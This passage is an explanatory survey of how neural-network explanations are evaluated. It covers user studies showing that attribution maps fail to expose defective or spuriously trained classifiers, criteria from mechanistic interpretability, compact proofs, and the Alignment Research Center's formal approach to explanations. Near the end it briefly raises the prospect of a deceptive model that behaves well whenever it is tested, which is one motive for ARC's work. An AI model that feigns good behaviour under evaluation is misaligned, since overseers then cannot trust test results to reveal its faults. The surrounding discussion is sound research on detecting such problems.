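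In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo and colleagues gave people attribution maps and asked them to judge whether a classifier was fit to use. The participants mostly failed to identify defective models from the maps and relied instead on whether the predicted labels were right.

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, a 2022 paper by the same group, studied faults that the user doesn't know to look for. The group trained networks to rely on planted signals that had nothing to do with the task. The explanations tested, including attribution maps, were ineffective when the user didn't know the signal in advance, especially when it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Such a fault is harder to spot than the anecdote about tanks suggests, because a blurred background gives the map no obvious place to highlight. The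 attribution maps could also suggest that a network relied on a planted signal when it did not.

*The Effectiveness of Feature Attribution Methods and Its Correlation with Automatic Evaluation Scores* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested whether feature attribution maps help people and a classifier label pictures together. Overall, the maps helped no more than similar pictures from the training data. On dog breeds, people who saw the maps and worked with the classifier did worse than the classifier alone.

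A poor result in these studies can come from an inaccurate map, a viewer who misreads an accurate one, or a task that needs different information. The studies are strong evidence against assuming that a map will help just because it looks convincing, but they don't show that gradients are useless to a specialist who runs further tests.

### Explanations that describe the mechanism

All the criteria so far select from a list of causes. Some researchers argue that no list of input factors is enough, because an explanation of a network has to describe how it computes its output. The one-ReLU and two-ReLU versions of f have the same gradients, Shapley values and actual causes among the inputs, so a list of these can't distinguish them, but someone who wants to repair or modify the network needs to know which version it is.

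Mechanistic interpretability tries to reconstruct the algorithms inside trained networks. To judge its results, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, combine four views from the philosophy of science: a Bayesian view, Thomas Kuhn's criteria for choosing between theories, David Deutsch's idea that a good explanation is hard to vary without spoiling it, and a view that values general laws. Many of the resulting virtues, such as accuracy, simplicity and scope, depend on the explanation and its subject, not on the audience.

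Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs a promising approach. A compact proof uses knowledge of a network's mechanism to prove something about its behaviour with less computation. Suppose we want to prove that g outputs more than 0.5 only if both inputs are above 0.5. If each input ranges from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, checking every combination takes 10,201 runs. If we know that g never falls when an input rises, we need only two runs, at (0.5, 1) and (1, 0.5), which both give exactly 0.5. The saving measures how much the knowledge explains. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that the field still needs a clear definition of simplicity, so moving to mechanisms doesn't settle that dispute.

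The Alignment Research Center is trying to define mechanistic explanations formally, and wants to use them to recognise when a new input may lead a network to behave anomalously. A program estimates some quantity of the network, such as how often it gives a certain answer, and an explanation is additional information that makes the estimate accurate. Suppose two units inside a network are each active half the time. Without an explanation, the program treats them as independent and estimates that both are active in 25 per cent of cases. With the explanation that both units compute the same thing, the estimate rises to 50 per cent.

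Critics have asked which facts such an explanation may take as given. A language model predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because the words occur together in its training text, and studying the network won't reveal why they do. This has to be taken as a fact about the data. But if some facts can be taken as given, "this model behaves well whenever we test it" might be one of them. ARC most wants to explain this kind of fact, because a deceptive model would also behave well in tests. The critics also point out that a model may depend on tools such as the internet, whose behaviour can't be explained by an account of the network alone.

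ARC's researchers reply that they now separate the two kinds of fact. They want to explain everything that follows from the network's computation, and to learn facts about the outside world from data, preferring simple facts. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, while "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. This is clearer than treating some facts about the computation as unexplained, but ARC still has to show that it can explain trained networks this way, even networks that don't depend on the outside world.

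ARC also expects the explanation of a trillion-parameter network to need roughly a trillion parameters itself. A program could use that explanation to estimate how the network will behave, but a patient who asks why the scan came back "tumour" would still need someone to choose a few sentences from it.
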